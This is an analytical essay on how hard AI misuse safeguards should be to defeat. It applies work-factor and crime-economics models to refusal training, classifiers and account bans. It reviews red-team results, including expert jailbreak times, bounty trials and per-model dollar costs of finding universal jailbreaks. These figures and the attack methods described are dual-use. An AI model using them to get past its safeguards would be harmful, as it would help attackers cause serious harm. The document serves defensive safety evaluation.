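# How hard to defeat must AI misuse safeguards be?

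## What is a work factor, and how does it apply to AI safeguards?

Misuse safeguards are measures that AI developers take to keep people from using their models to do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into protected computer systems. They range from training a model to refuse certain requests to checking who its users are. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which attacks models in cooperation with their developers to find weaknesses, reports that it has got past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

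The *work factor* of a protection is the time, money, skill or computation an attacker needs to defeat it. If every safeguard can fail, the difficulty of defeating it is what matters. Builders of locks, safes and ciphers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A breakable safeguard may still do its job if the people who want to break it lack the means, or a good enough reason, to make the effort.

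### The layers around a hosted model

Most people use an AI model through a website, an app or a programming interface, while the model runs on the developer's machines. Hosting a model this way lets the developer put protections between the user and the model, and change them at any time. The developer has no such control over an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Anyone with the file can, with few resources, remove the trained refusals and switch off the other protections.

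Refusal is the layer of safeguards inside the model. Developers train the model to turn down harmful requests, with varying success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, its new model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Classifiers are AI models, separate from the main model, that flag harmful material. An input filter checks what the user writes, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. OpenAI also has classifiers that examine activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a request. All of these have to decide quickly. Monitoring after the fact can be slower and can draw on several conversations at once, which helps against a user who has split a harmful project into pieces that look harmless.

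When monitoring detects possible misuse, the developer can act against the account. The measures in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* include disabling the account, banning the same user's other accounts and trying to stop that person from opening new ones. If OpenAI rates an account as higher-risk but does not ban it, Astra refuses a broader range of requests from it. Identity checks support both bans and restrictions by making it harder for someone to return an hour later under another name. Under vetted access, which is stricter still, the developer withholds a model's most dangerous abilities from the public and offers them only to approved users. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first, and later to more people doing defensive work, through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

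These layers need maintenance. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* lists "maintenance safeguards" as a separate category, alongside safeguards that stop harmful use of a system and those that keep attackers from accessing it. Some companies pay bounties to outsiders who report weaknesses. OpenAI tests new models against the jailbreaks that worked on earlier ones.

The layers also get in the way of honest users. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. A developer therefore has to decide how much protection is enough, rather than adding more until all doubt is gone.

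### Jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks

A *jailbreak* is an input or method that makes a model give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Many jailbreaks matter little. A screenshot of a toxic chatbot reply shows that one request got through once, but someone attempting a dangerous laboratory procedure needs a long series of correct answers.

This is why evaluators look for the *universal jailbreak*, which works on most harmful requests in a domain, so the attacker doesn't have to find a new one for each question. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's testing, compared it to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information out of a model. If a project takes 200 questions and getting each one past the safeguards takes an hour, the attacker faces 200 hours of work. A universal jailbreak that took ten hours to find would cut that by 95%.

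The test should include accuracy because a jailbreak that gets past the safeguards may also make the model's answers less accurate. But the universal jailbreaks that the AI Security Institute found got forbidden information nearly as accurate as a similarly capable model without safeguards would have given.

### Where the idea comes from

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, borrowed the work factor from analysts of physical security in a 1975 tutorial on protecting information in computers. It compares the resources needed to get round a mechanism with those of a potential attacker. Their example was a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possible values. An attacker who has to type each guess at a terminal, at ten seconds a guess, would need about 53 days of nonstop typing to try them all. A computer that tests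 a million guesses a second would finish in less than half a second. Whether the password is adequate therefore depends on the attacker's resources.

Saltzer and Schroeder thought the work factor principle applied only imperfectly to computers, and their reason is directly relevant to AI. For many mechanisms, the work factor can't be calculated. Even if a systematic attack is logically impossible, an intruder can get in by waiting for a hardware fault or searching for a mistake in the program, and nobody can reliably predict how long either will take.

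They also borrowed the related idea of compromise recording, in which a mechanism that reliably reveals a breach can sometimes replace one that prevents it. For example, a commander who learns that the enemy has seen the battle plan can draw up another. Monitoring and account bans rest partly on the same idea, but a developer who closes an account cannot take back instructions the user has already read.

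### Ciphers: a work factor from arithmetic

Work factors are easiest to calculate for encryption. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, and an attacker who knows no shortcut must try keys until one fits. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys, and so doubles the work.

Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, used the work factor to calculate how long a key should be. They listed the kinds of attacker a business might face, gave each a budget, and calculated how fast the hardware it could buy would find a 56-bit key. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), then the American government's standard cipher, used keys of that length. From these speeds they derived the key length needed for protection in late 1995.

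| Attacker | Budget | Average time to find a 56-bit key | Key length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hacker | $400 | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | 556 days | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 3 hours | 60 bits |
| Big company | $10 million | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

In the bottom row, an agency with $300 million to spend on custom chips finds a 56-bit key in 12 seconds, at a cost of $38 if the price of the machine is spread over three years of constant use. A 75-bit key is 19 bits longer, which multiplies the work by 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, so finding one takes about 70 days and costs about $20 million. The machine could find only five such keys a year, and Blaze and colleagues called 75 bits adequate because the victims "would have to be fat targets indeed". For secrets that had to last another 20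 years, they added 14 bits, assuming that the computing power available for a given sum doubles every 18 months. This gave a recommended minimum of about 90 bits.

Cryptographers advised protecting every message at the level the most sensitive one requires, because strong encryption takes little more computing than weak encryption. AI developers face a harder tradeoff, because a stricter filter blocks more legitimate work.

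The method has weaknesses even in cryptography. It assumes that no shortcut exists, which Blaze and colleagues said cryptographers regard as "rash"; many would use keys two or more times as long as the table requires. It also relies on a list of attackers, but according to *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, an organisation can rarely identify its attackers, and can gauge their power even less. That paper instead assumes that DES, introduced in 1977, was good enough for commerce until 1982, and extrapolates from that level of security. AI safeguards have no settled record of this kind to start from. Attackers' budgets can also mislead, because motivation can make up for a lack of money, as *Schneider on Security* points out.

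### Safes: a work factor from trials

Burglary-resistant safes are a closer parallel to AI safeguards, because their ratings come from people trying to break in. UL (2009) lists the classes in the American standard, which run from TL-15, a test with tools against the door and front face, to TXTL-60X6, in which testers may use tools, torches and explosives against the door and body. The number in a TL rating is how many minutes the safe must resist attack. The retailer Safe and Vault Store explains that these are minutes of net working time, counted only while a tool is touching the safe, so a real burglary would take far longer.

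The test conditions favour the attacker. Two skilled testers carry out the TL-15 test, according to *A TL Rated Safe Guide* by the manufacturer American Security Safes. For the TL-30X6 class, Safe and Vault Store adds, the testers study the blueprints for weak points in advance, then attack the safe with carbide drills and power saws. They succeed if they open the door or make a six-square-inch hole right through. Such a rating is a modest claim, because a TL-15 safe passes even if it would have given way in the sixteenth minute, and its 15 minutes hold only for the listed tools.

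### What is different about AI

The work factor of an AI safeguard also has to be measured through trials. An attacker searches for a wording or procedure that gets past the safeguards, rather than trying every key in a fixed set. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the work factor of such indirect attacks was impossible to calculate. There can also be many successful attacks to find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a contributor found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Evaluators therefore time experts as they try to break the safeguards. The AI Security Institute needed 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

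Davies, whose team measures time to attack, called it "a pretty rough metric". The hours are those of specialists, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. When testers succeed after seven hours, they show that the safeguard can be beaten in that time, but there may be a faster method they didn't find. A failure shows only that this team did not find a way in the time it had. Key length also sets only an upper limit on the strength of a cipher, but cryptographers had studied DES in public for some two decades and thought highly of it. No AI safeguard has a comparable history. Makers of safes can also anticipate attacks more easily, since a burglar's drill is much like a tester's, while jailbreakers work with ideas that nobody can fully list in advance.

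Another difference is that anyone who learns a universal jailbreak can use it until the developer closes the gap, whereas an encryption key opens only the messages encrypted with it. After the intelligence agency in the table finds one 56-bit key, finding the next costs it another $38. (A published shortcut against a cipher would spread as a jailbreak does, which is one more reason to call the no-shortcut assumption rash.) In the institute's 10-minute result, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already publicly known, so somebody else had done most of the work. The seven-hour result required a new jailbreak. The first figure is therefore closer to the time it takes to reuse a jailbreak, and the second to the time it takes to discover one.

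Finally, the effort needed to defeat a safeguard can fall without warning. Blaze and colleagues expected attacks on ciphers to become cheaper at a steady pace, which a formula can capture. Progress against AI safeguards comes in jumps, when someone thinks of a new kind of attack. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Defenders can raise the effort required just as abruptly by repairing a weakness or adding a classifier, and Davies describes two years in which each advance by the defenders led his team to devise more sophisticated attacks. A measured work factor should therefore be reported with its date, and the AI Security Institute advises developers to reassess their safeguards regularly after release, even when the first assessment found them strong enough.

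## When does an attack cost more than it is worth?

Defenders should raise the cost of a successful attack, preferably far above the attacker's likely gain, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). The report is by the Microsoft staff who attack the company's AI products to find weaknesses.

This ignores what attackers do after deciding that the model isn't worth using. They can drop the plan or carry it out some other way, and the difference matters enormously to everyone else.

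### The attacker's two comparisons

Four quantities, all in dollars, are enough to state the argument exactly:

- V is what the harm is worth to the attacker, meaning the most they would spend on causing it. This is their *willingness to pay*.
- M is the cost of causing the harm with the help of an unguarded model, including materials and the attacker's own time.
- A is the cost of the best route that does not use this model, such as hiring an expert or using another developer's model.
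- S is the *evasion cost*, the extra effort that the safeguards add to M.

With the guarded model, the attacker pays M + S. If that is more than V, they do better to give up. If it is more than A, they do better to take the other route. So the model is no longer worth using once M + S exceeds the smaller of V and A, or in other words once

S > min(V, A) − M.

If M alone is greater than V or A, the right-hand side is negative. The model is then no use to this attacker and needs no safeguards against them.

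Suppose that M is $20,000, A is $60,000, and V, the value of the harm to the attacker, is $100,000. The smaller of V and A is $60,000, so S has to exceed $40,000. If S is $45,000, the guarded model costs $65,000, and the attacker pays $60,000 for the other route instead. The harm still happens, and the safeguard's only effect is that the attacker spends $40,000 more than an unguarded model would have cost. Raising S to a million dollars would have no further effect, because the attacker has already stopped using the model.

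Suppose instead that the harm is worth only $50,000 to the attacker and the other figures are unchanged. The other route costs $10,000 more than that, so it is not worth taking. If S exceeds $30,000, the attacker gives up, and this time the safeguard prevents the harm.

A safeguard that makes the model cost more to use than the harm is worth to the attacker therefore prevents the harm, provided that the attacker has no affordable alternative. If it only makes the model cost more than the alternative, it removes just the model's contribution. In both cases the danger is the same as it would have been without the model, and no safeguard on a model can reduce it further. The difference A − M, here $40,000, is what an unguarded model saves the attacker. It is one measure of *uplift*, the help that access to a model gives someone who wants to cause harm. A developer who promises only not to add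 to existing dangers can set S by this figure, but one who claims to prevent attacks must also show that A is greater than V.

The developer has little control over A. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models and found that the cost of finding a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between them, so an attacker stopped by one model could try another.

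### Penalties and the odds of success

The costs so far are ones the attacker is sure to pay. Punishment is a cost they may have to pay, and the standard way of counting it comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker, an economist, treated crime as a choice like any other. People commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. He wrote the expected benefit as

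EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where Y is the income from the offence, p is the chance of conviction, f is the punishment converted into money, and U is a function that gives the satisfaction a person gets from a given income. For someone who cares only about the average result, this reduces to Y − pf. The expected penalty pf is simply one more cost.

An attacker who sees a 5% chance of conviction and would pay $200,000 to avoid the sentence faces an expected penalty of $10,000. If the harm is worth $50,000 to them, the S needed to stop them falls from $30,000 to $20,000. If the harm is worth $100,000, the penalty may make no difference. If the police are equally likely to catch the attacker on either route, both routes cost $10,000 more, and the attacker still switches when S passes $40,000. Only extra risk from using the model would lower that figure. A developer can create this risk by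 monitoring its users and reporting the worst of them to the police, but not when the attacker runs a downloaded model at home.

Two penalties with the same expected cost can differ in how well they deter. A 10% chance of losing $100,000 and a 20% chance of losing $50,000 both cost $10,000 on average, but someone who enjoys risk prefers the first, so a higher chance of conviction deters them more than a proportionally heavier sentence. Becker cited studies of seven kinds of felony in the United States in which the chance of conviction usually had a greater effect than the severity of the sentence, and inferred that offenders on the whole like risk. If people who misuse AI are similar, which is only a guess so far, catching more of them will deter misuse more than punishing a few of them more harshly.

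The attack may also fail. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, calculated the expected profit of a computer thief as the chance of success times the loot, minus the chance of conviction times the fine. They defined the right amount of security as the point where the attacker's costs outweigh the benefits. The same step extends the inequality. Let s be the chance that the attack succeeds with the model, and r the chance that it succeeds by the other route. Leaving penalties aside, the attacker abandons the model once

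S > sV − M − max(0, rV − A).

The last term is the attacker's expected profit from the other route, or zero if that route loses money. When both routes are certain to work, the formula gives the same answer as before.

Unequal odds of success can change what the attacker does as well as how large S must be. Suppose the attacker who values the harm at $100,000 has a 90% chance of success with the model and only 50% with the other route. The other route now yields $50,000 on average and costs $60,000, so the attacker will not take it. S must exceed $70,000 instead of $40,000 because the model has become more valuable to the attacker, but an attacker who gives up on the model now gives up altogether. Safeguards can also lower s, the chance of success. If the only available jailbreak makes the model's answers worse and reduces that chance from 90% to 60%, the attempt's expected value falls by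 $30,000, and an S of $40,000 is enough again.

Some attackers can spread the cost of evasion over many crimes. Schechter and Smith considered a thief who uses one unreported software flaw on victim after victim until somebody detects and repairs it. The flaw is worth the expected profit of one theft divided by the chance that a theft exposes it. If each theft brings in $3,000 on average and has a 10% chance of exposing the flaw, the thief can expect ten thefts and $30,000. Doubling the chance of exposure halves this to $15,000. Much the same is true of a fraudster with a universal jailbreak. With these figures, a jailbreak that costs $20,000 to find is profitable if the chance of exposure is 10% but loses money if it is 20%, even though the safeguards are just as hard to defeat. For such an attacker, V is the value of everything they can do before the developer blocks the jailbreak.

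### Why most possible attacks never happen

Internet crime offers some evidence that attackers do weigh costs in this way. Most users go unharmed each year, although many take few precautions. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue that this is because an attack on many people must be profitable on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog will occasionally let an attacker into their bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

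Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, says an attack is worthwhile when E{G} − C > 0, where E{G} is the average gain per attack, counting failures, and C is the cost. The cost includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money, both of which are harder than they look. If one user in 10,000 is worth robbing and a thief needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the thief must find a visible feature that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so a thief who gets into an account also needs accomplices to pass the money on before the fraud is discovered, and each accomplice can be used for only one or two transfers. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million.

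Herley argues that a defender doesn't have to block every possible attack. Otherwise, any imperfect protection would be worthless, and it would be hard to explain why criminals don't rob everyone every day. People who conclude that AI safeguards are pointless because testers can break every one of them are wrongly assuming that safeguards must stop every attack to be useful.

However, this evidence applies only partly to AI misuse. Herley's analysis is limited to criminals who want money, and it fits AI-assisted fraud well. Someone who wants to build a weapon doesn't have to pick profitable victims out of two billion people or turn anything into cash, so they don't face two of the obstacles that hold back thieves. Many targets also escape because nobody has attacked them, so a safeguard that has seen no serious misuse may be either strong or untested.

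*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), an earlier paper by Herley, distinguishes attacks that need fresh effort for each victim from those that take almost the same total effort however many people they reach. An attacker who uses the first kind has to look for unusually valuable victims. A universal jailbreak similarly lets an attacker do nearly all the work of evading safeguards once, instead of repeating it for every question.

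### Attackers take the easiest route

If attackers weigh the effort an attack takes, they will also avoid needlessly clever methods. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, used this point to criticize a large body of research on inputs that trick machine-learning systems into errors. A common worry in that research was that somebody might alter a stop sign in a way that people would not notice but that would make a self-driving car misread it. Knocking the sign over works every time and takes no expertise, whereas the subtle alteration takes expertise and may not work on a real car. An engineer who made the car immune to subtle alterations would have blocked an attack that nobody had much reason to use.

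Likewise, S is the cost of the cheapest way through the safeguards, which may not be the one the developer has studied, and A is the cost of the cheapest way around them. Microsoft's red team reported that real adversaries seldom used expensive attacks because most models were still cheap to jailbreak. A developer who blocks only the attacks seen so far should therefore expect attackers to switch to somewhat more expensive ones, as long as the total cost stays below both V and A.

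Gilmer and colleagues thought that an imperfect defence could still be useful. Companies run statistical malware detectors knowing that a motivated programmer can fool them, often where programmers have little to gain from trying. An imperfect detector can also be useful if it looks for features that are hard for the attacker to change. A classifier that guards an AI model can be useful under the same conditions.

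### Attackers who want something other than money

One objection is that the most frightening attackers do not weigh costs against gains. Schechter and Smith leave terrorists out of their main model for this reason. They assume that a thief will not stage an attack he expects to lose money on, but a terrorist benefits from the damage itself and may feel he has little to lose if the police catch him. Herley's condition has the same gap, since no cost can outweigh an infinite gain.

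V need not be a sum the attacker hopes to receive. Becker counted "psychic" as well as monetary income, and a person who wants revenge will still give up only so much for it. Even an attacker with no such limit cannot spend more than they have, so if their budget is smaller than V, it replaces V in the inequality. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as a lone attacker with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. With M at $20,000, an S of just over $10,000 makes the guarded model too expensive for such a person. The other route, at $60,000, was already too expensive, so the harm does not happen however much they want it.

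This reply works well for a lone fanatic without money but badly for a state, whose budget may exceed any evasion cost a developer can impose. It must also account for the hours a fanatic will work unpaid. Clymer and colleagues measure willingness to pay in time, which suits fanatics better than dollars do. The expected penalty is the weakest part of the argument, because it means very little to someone who expects to die in the attack.

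### Small gains and enormous losses

Herley quotes a textbook rule that the protection of a computer system should be in keeping with its value, and complains that it is too vague to act on, partly because it leaves open whose valuation counts. This hardly matters in ordinary theft, where the thief gains roughly what the victim loses, but in other crimes the two amounts can be very different. Attackers once spent several hours breaking into the Twitter and iTunes accounts of the journalist Matt Honan, and wiped several of his devices. Herley doubts that they could have made any money from it. The gap could be much wider for an attack meant to kill large numbers of people, with the attacker willing to spend $50,000 on something that costs society billions. A safeguard designed around the attacker's $50,000 looks very cheap compared with such a loss.

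The attacker's decision depends on V, not on society's loss, so a low V makes an attacker easier to deter. If $50,000 really is their limit, an S slightly above $30,000 will stop them, whether the attack would have cost society a million dollars or a billion.

Society's loss matters when the developer decides how sure to be of its safeguards. Becker separated the harm to society from the gain to offenders, and looked for the level of enforcement that minimises the total loss, including the cost of enforcement. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, writes that this implies an optimal amount of crime, since preventing the last few offences may cost more than the harm they cause.

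Suppose a developer thinks V has a 90% chance of being $50,000 and a 10% chance of being $90,000, M is still $20,000, and the attacker can afford no other route. An S of $35,000 is enough only if the lower figure is right. Raising S to $75,000 covers both, but the stricter safeguards also block, say, $2 million of legitimate work. If the attack would cost society $5 million, the extra protection saves $500,000 on average, which is less than the value of the work it blocks. It is well worth having if the attack would cost $1 billion, because it then saves $100 million on average. The objection gives a developer good reason to leave a wide margin above its best estimate of V, but no reason to replace V with society's loss.

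### One attacker may be enough

Herley's condition is about averages, which suit crimes like fraud, where the total damage is a sum of many small losses. A safeguard that deters 99% of fraudsters removes most of the fraud. But one successful attack is enough for a catastrophe, so the risk can remain high even when the typical attacker is deterred. Suppose 1,000 people would each attempt a catastrophic attack if the model were unguarded, and a safeguard deters 99% of them. If each of the remaining ten independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

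This is the most serious objection. It rules out any argument of the form "the average attacker would not bother", at least for harms that a single success could cause. The developer has to consider all attackers, including the few who would spend the most. Clymer and colleagues do this by comparing the evasion cost with a distribution of willingness to pay. In the imaginary case, a stronger safeguard that deters 99.9% of attackers leaves one attacker and a 5% chance of catastrophe, so increasing S further can still be very valuable after nearly everyone has given up.

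Even the most extreme attackers don't justify raising S without limit. If someone's V is very high, it probably exceeds A, so they will take the other route if misusing the model becomes too difficult. No safeguard on this model can stop that person, so the developer gains nothing by raising S past the point where they switch. Developers should base the standard on attackers who would go to great lengths and have no other route worth taking. How many such people exist is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer for rare and terrible crimes.

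### What the defender cannot know

Cryptographers can calculate the cost of trying every key, but the developer of an AI model has to guess at V, which only the attacker knows, and at A, which depends on the attacker's skills and contacts. Even in ordinary cybercrime, where there are many offenders to study, Allodi (2018) found that the factors behind attackers' economic decisions remained unclear and that nobody had quantified them. He infiltrated a prominent Russian cybercrime market to observe them directly. Herley accepts that some judgements have to wait for events, and would give priority to attacks that criminals already profit from. That is reasonable advice for spam, but following it for catastrophic attacks would mean waiting for the first catastrophe.

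Clymer and colleagues ask experts to estimate the unknown quantities conservatively. They call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. That seems right as long as the developer treats the output as a range and checks whether the decision would change if the experts were wrong by a factor of two or three.

Sometimes the developer doesn't need to estimate V. If S is greater than A − M, the model isn't worth using however much the attacker values the harm, because the smaller of V and A can never be greater than A. In the clear-cut case Clymer and colleagues describe, getting past the safeguards takes users longer than the model's help would save them, so experts can conclude without a detailed calculation that the safeguards are adequate. A is also easier to investigate than V, because a developer can pay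 people to try the other routes and measure the time and money they take, but can't run a trial to measure how much an attacker values a massacre.

The shortcut works best for attackers who already have good alternatives. A trained specialist may save little by using the model, so A − M is small and a modest evasion cost exceeds it. A novice may have no other workable route, which makes A − M too large to use as a target. The developer must then go back to estimating how much time and money the novice would spend. These novices are also the people an unguarded model would help most.

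## How much effort does it take to defeat present safeguards?

S, the evasion cost, is the easiest of the four quantities in the inequality to measure, because testers can attack a guarded model themselves and record what it takes. They report it in hours of expert work, dollars paid for using the model, or hours of computing time. Their trials also differ in who attacked, what counted as success and how much of the defences the attackers could see, so two accurate figures for the same model can be far apart.

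Some published figures don't measure effort. OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra means that 8.5% of the requests in its tests got through, but it doesn't show how long those requests took to devise.

### Anthropic's two trials

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, twice asked outsiders to attack its classifiers and reported the results in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). In the first trial, 405 invited red-teamers, people who attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses, spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total without finding a universal jailbreak. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to produce answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's on most of the questions.

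The second trial was a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. A grader marked each answer against a list of expected details and told the entrants how they had done. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50.

Those 50 hours are an average over the winners. They leave out the time of the other 335 people, and of anyone who failed at the first question, so they understate how long somebody setting out to break the system should expect to spend. Anthropic doesn't give a total, but if, for illustration, the 335 had put in ten hours each, they and the winners together would have spent about 3,550 hours on four successes, or nearly 900 hours per success. The 33 hours measure how quickly the best of several hundred people could do it.

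The challenge also shows that jailbreaks can be more or less universal. Entrants who already had answers to seven questions still needed at least three hours of active effort for the eighth. The earlier example, in which a universal jailbreak answered 200 questions with no further effort, therefore looks like a best case for the attacker. Anthropic expects that a novice trying to make a weapon would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. At three hours a question, 50 questions would add 150 hours to the original search.

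The grader's feedback made the task easier than a real attack. The entrants received at least 40 rounds of it on the sixth question. A criminal has no grader, and one who lacks the knowledge to judge an answer can't tell whether a jailbreak has produced a correct answer or a confident but wrong one.

Anthropic lists several reasons not to treat these hours as a measure of its released product's strength. The trials tested earlier versions of the classifiers. The production versions are smaller and meant to block fewer harmless requests, so they could be easier to beat. Some questions are easier to get past the classifiers than others, and a real attacker may need the easy ones. Classifiers of this kind were also still unusual, and jailbreakers will probably get better at dealing with them.

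To check the first of these worries, Anthropic replayed successful attacks from earlier testing. The system that had survived thousands of hours of red-teaming blocked 93.1% of them, and the version about to be released blocked 98.3%. This is decent evidence that the new classifiers were no weaker against old attacks, but it can't show how long a person would need to think of a new one.

### Expert hours at the AI Security Institute

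Specialists at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, according to UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The useful measurement is therefore how long it took them, which UK AISI records.

The rise described earlier, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours in six months, is a factor of about 40. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts among the most heavily defended domains. The comparison covers only two models, and the specialist broke the first using a weakness that was already public. The rise is good evidence that a determined developer can make its model much harder to break, but it is a very poor basis for predicting that the required time will keep multiplying by 40.

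The time also varies widely among models of the same age. Davies said that his team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some developers' latest models and about five hours to jailbreak others. The time varies within a single model too, because developers have concentrated on a few kinds of misuse. For other kinds, the team needed about 10 minutes. A model can therefore do very well in its developer's own tests and still be quick to jailbreak on a subject those tests left out.

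Protection is uneven across subjects for two reasons. A classifier built to catch biological misuse does nothing about other kinds. Developers can also block requests more broadly in weapons biology than in computer security without annoying many customers, because weapons biology has fewer innocent uses. Consistent with this, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, on deliberately difficult test examples, the company's monitors caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. Protection can also be uneven within one kind of misuse. UK AISI found that models answered some harmful requests with no jailbreak.

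The institute found almost no relation between models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge and their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. The scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute judged that resistance depended instead on how much work the developer had put into its defences. So there is no reason to expect S to rise just because models become more capable, although the harm they could help with may well increase.

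The institute's specialists measured how long it took to make a model comply with forbidden requests. The institute cautions that compliance alone may be a poor measure of danger, since the answers could be wrong or a novice might be unable to use them. This caution applies to every figure in this field.

### A price in dollars

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures the effort in money. In June and July 2026, its researchers ran the same attacks against models from four developers. Timm and colleagues built the attacks by combining 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. A program picked 1,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

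To count as universal, an attack had to pass three rounds of testing in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. It had to work on half of eight harmful requests in the first round, half of 24 others in the second, and at least three-quarters of the domain's full set of 72 in the third. Dropping failed attacks early reduced the cost of testing.

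| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of each one found at random | Estimated cost of finding one, by domain (biology excluded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | more than $14,200 |

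In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, reports that the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 worked in every domain tested. Timm and colleagues' more detailed results contradict this, since no random or expert attack was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

Skill made a large difference. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. The expert had not tailored the attacks to either model, and they mostly exploited the same weaknesses that the random search had found.

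The two cost columns measure different things. The average is the money spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. At $58 each, the 63 found for Grok 4.5 imply a total of about $3,700, and Gemini's 18 imply about $5,000. Unlike Anthropic's 50 hours, these averages include the cost of all failed attempts.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and has to know that it is reliable. The last column allows for this. It assumes someone who tries each attack on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The attacker then tests each survivor on 103 requests in all, which is enough to tell an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time with reasonable confidence. The expected cost is

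cost = c × [8 + q(103 − 8)] × (n / W) × R,

where c is the price of one attempt, q is the share of attacks that survive the quick test, n is the number of attacks in the pool, and W is the number expected to pass both tests. R is a correction for near-copies. If ten successful attacks are all variations on one idea, the attacker has one weakness to find instead of ten, and the search takes longer.

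Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, a tenth of the attacks pass the quick test, 50 out of 1,000 would pass both, and R is 2. Each attack then takes 17.5 attempts on average and costs $1.75 to test. The attacker would test 20 attacks if all were distinct. The correction doubles this to 40, so the expected cost is $70.

The cost of defeating safeguards depends on how sensibly the attacker spends. An attacker who skips the quick test and runs every attack on the full 103 requests would pay between $719 and $954 to break Grok 4.5's safeguards outside biology, and between $1,900 and $6,200 to break Gemini 3.1 Pro's. When Timm and colleagues varied the settings of the quick test, the typical cost for Grok 4.5 ranged from $120 to $925, but the order of the models never changed, so the ranking is much more reliable than any single price.

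All these prices are also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They cover only what the developer charges for use of the model. They leave out the cost of developing the techniques, the software that combines them, the harmful test questions and the automatic graders, although eleven people made technical contributions to the project. They also leave out the expert's years of practice. Timm and colleagues therefore call the figures a meaningful comparison of difficulty, but not an absolute price for anyone without the tools. A novice without the toolkit could not count on breaking Grok 4.5 by this method for $58. But someone who had the toolkit and didn't care about statistical proof could stop testing sooner and pay less.

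The counts of universal attacks are probably too low. On 600 examples that people also judged, the automatic graders marked 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and 23.6% of the successful ones as failed. If these errors were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%, so some attacks that should have counted as universal may have fallen short.

### What a thousand failures prove

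For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, W is zero, so the formula gives an infinite cost. Nobody believes these models are unbreakable, so Timm and colleagues replace W with the largest value still plausible after so many failures.

Let p be the share of all possible combinations that are universal jailbreaks. The chance that n attacks picked at random all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e⁻ⁿᵖ for small p. This chance drops to 5% when np = −ln 0.05, or about 3. So after n failures and no successes, one can be 95% confident that p is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that p is below 0.3%. At that rate or lower, someone choosing at random should expect to try at least 333 attacks before finding one that works. Replacing W with 3 in the cost calculation gives $14,200.

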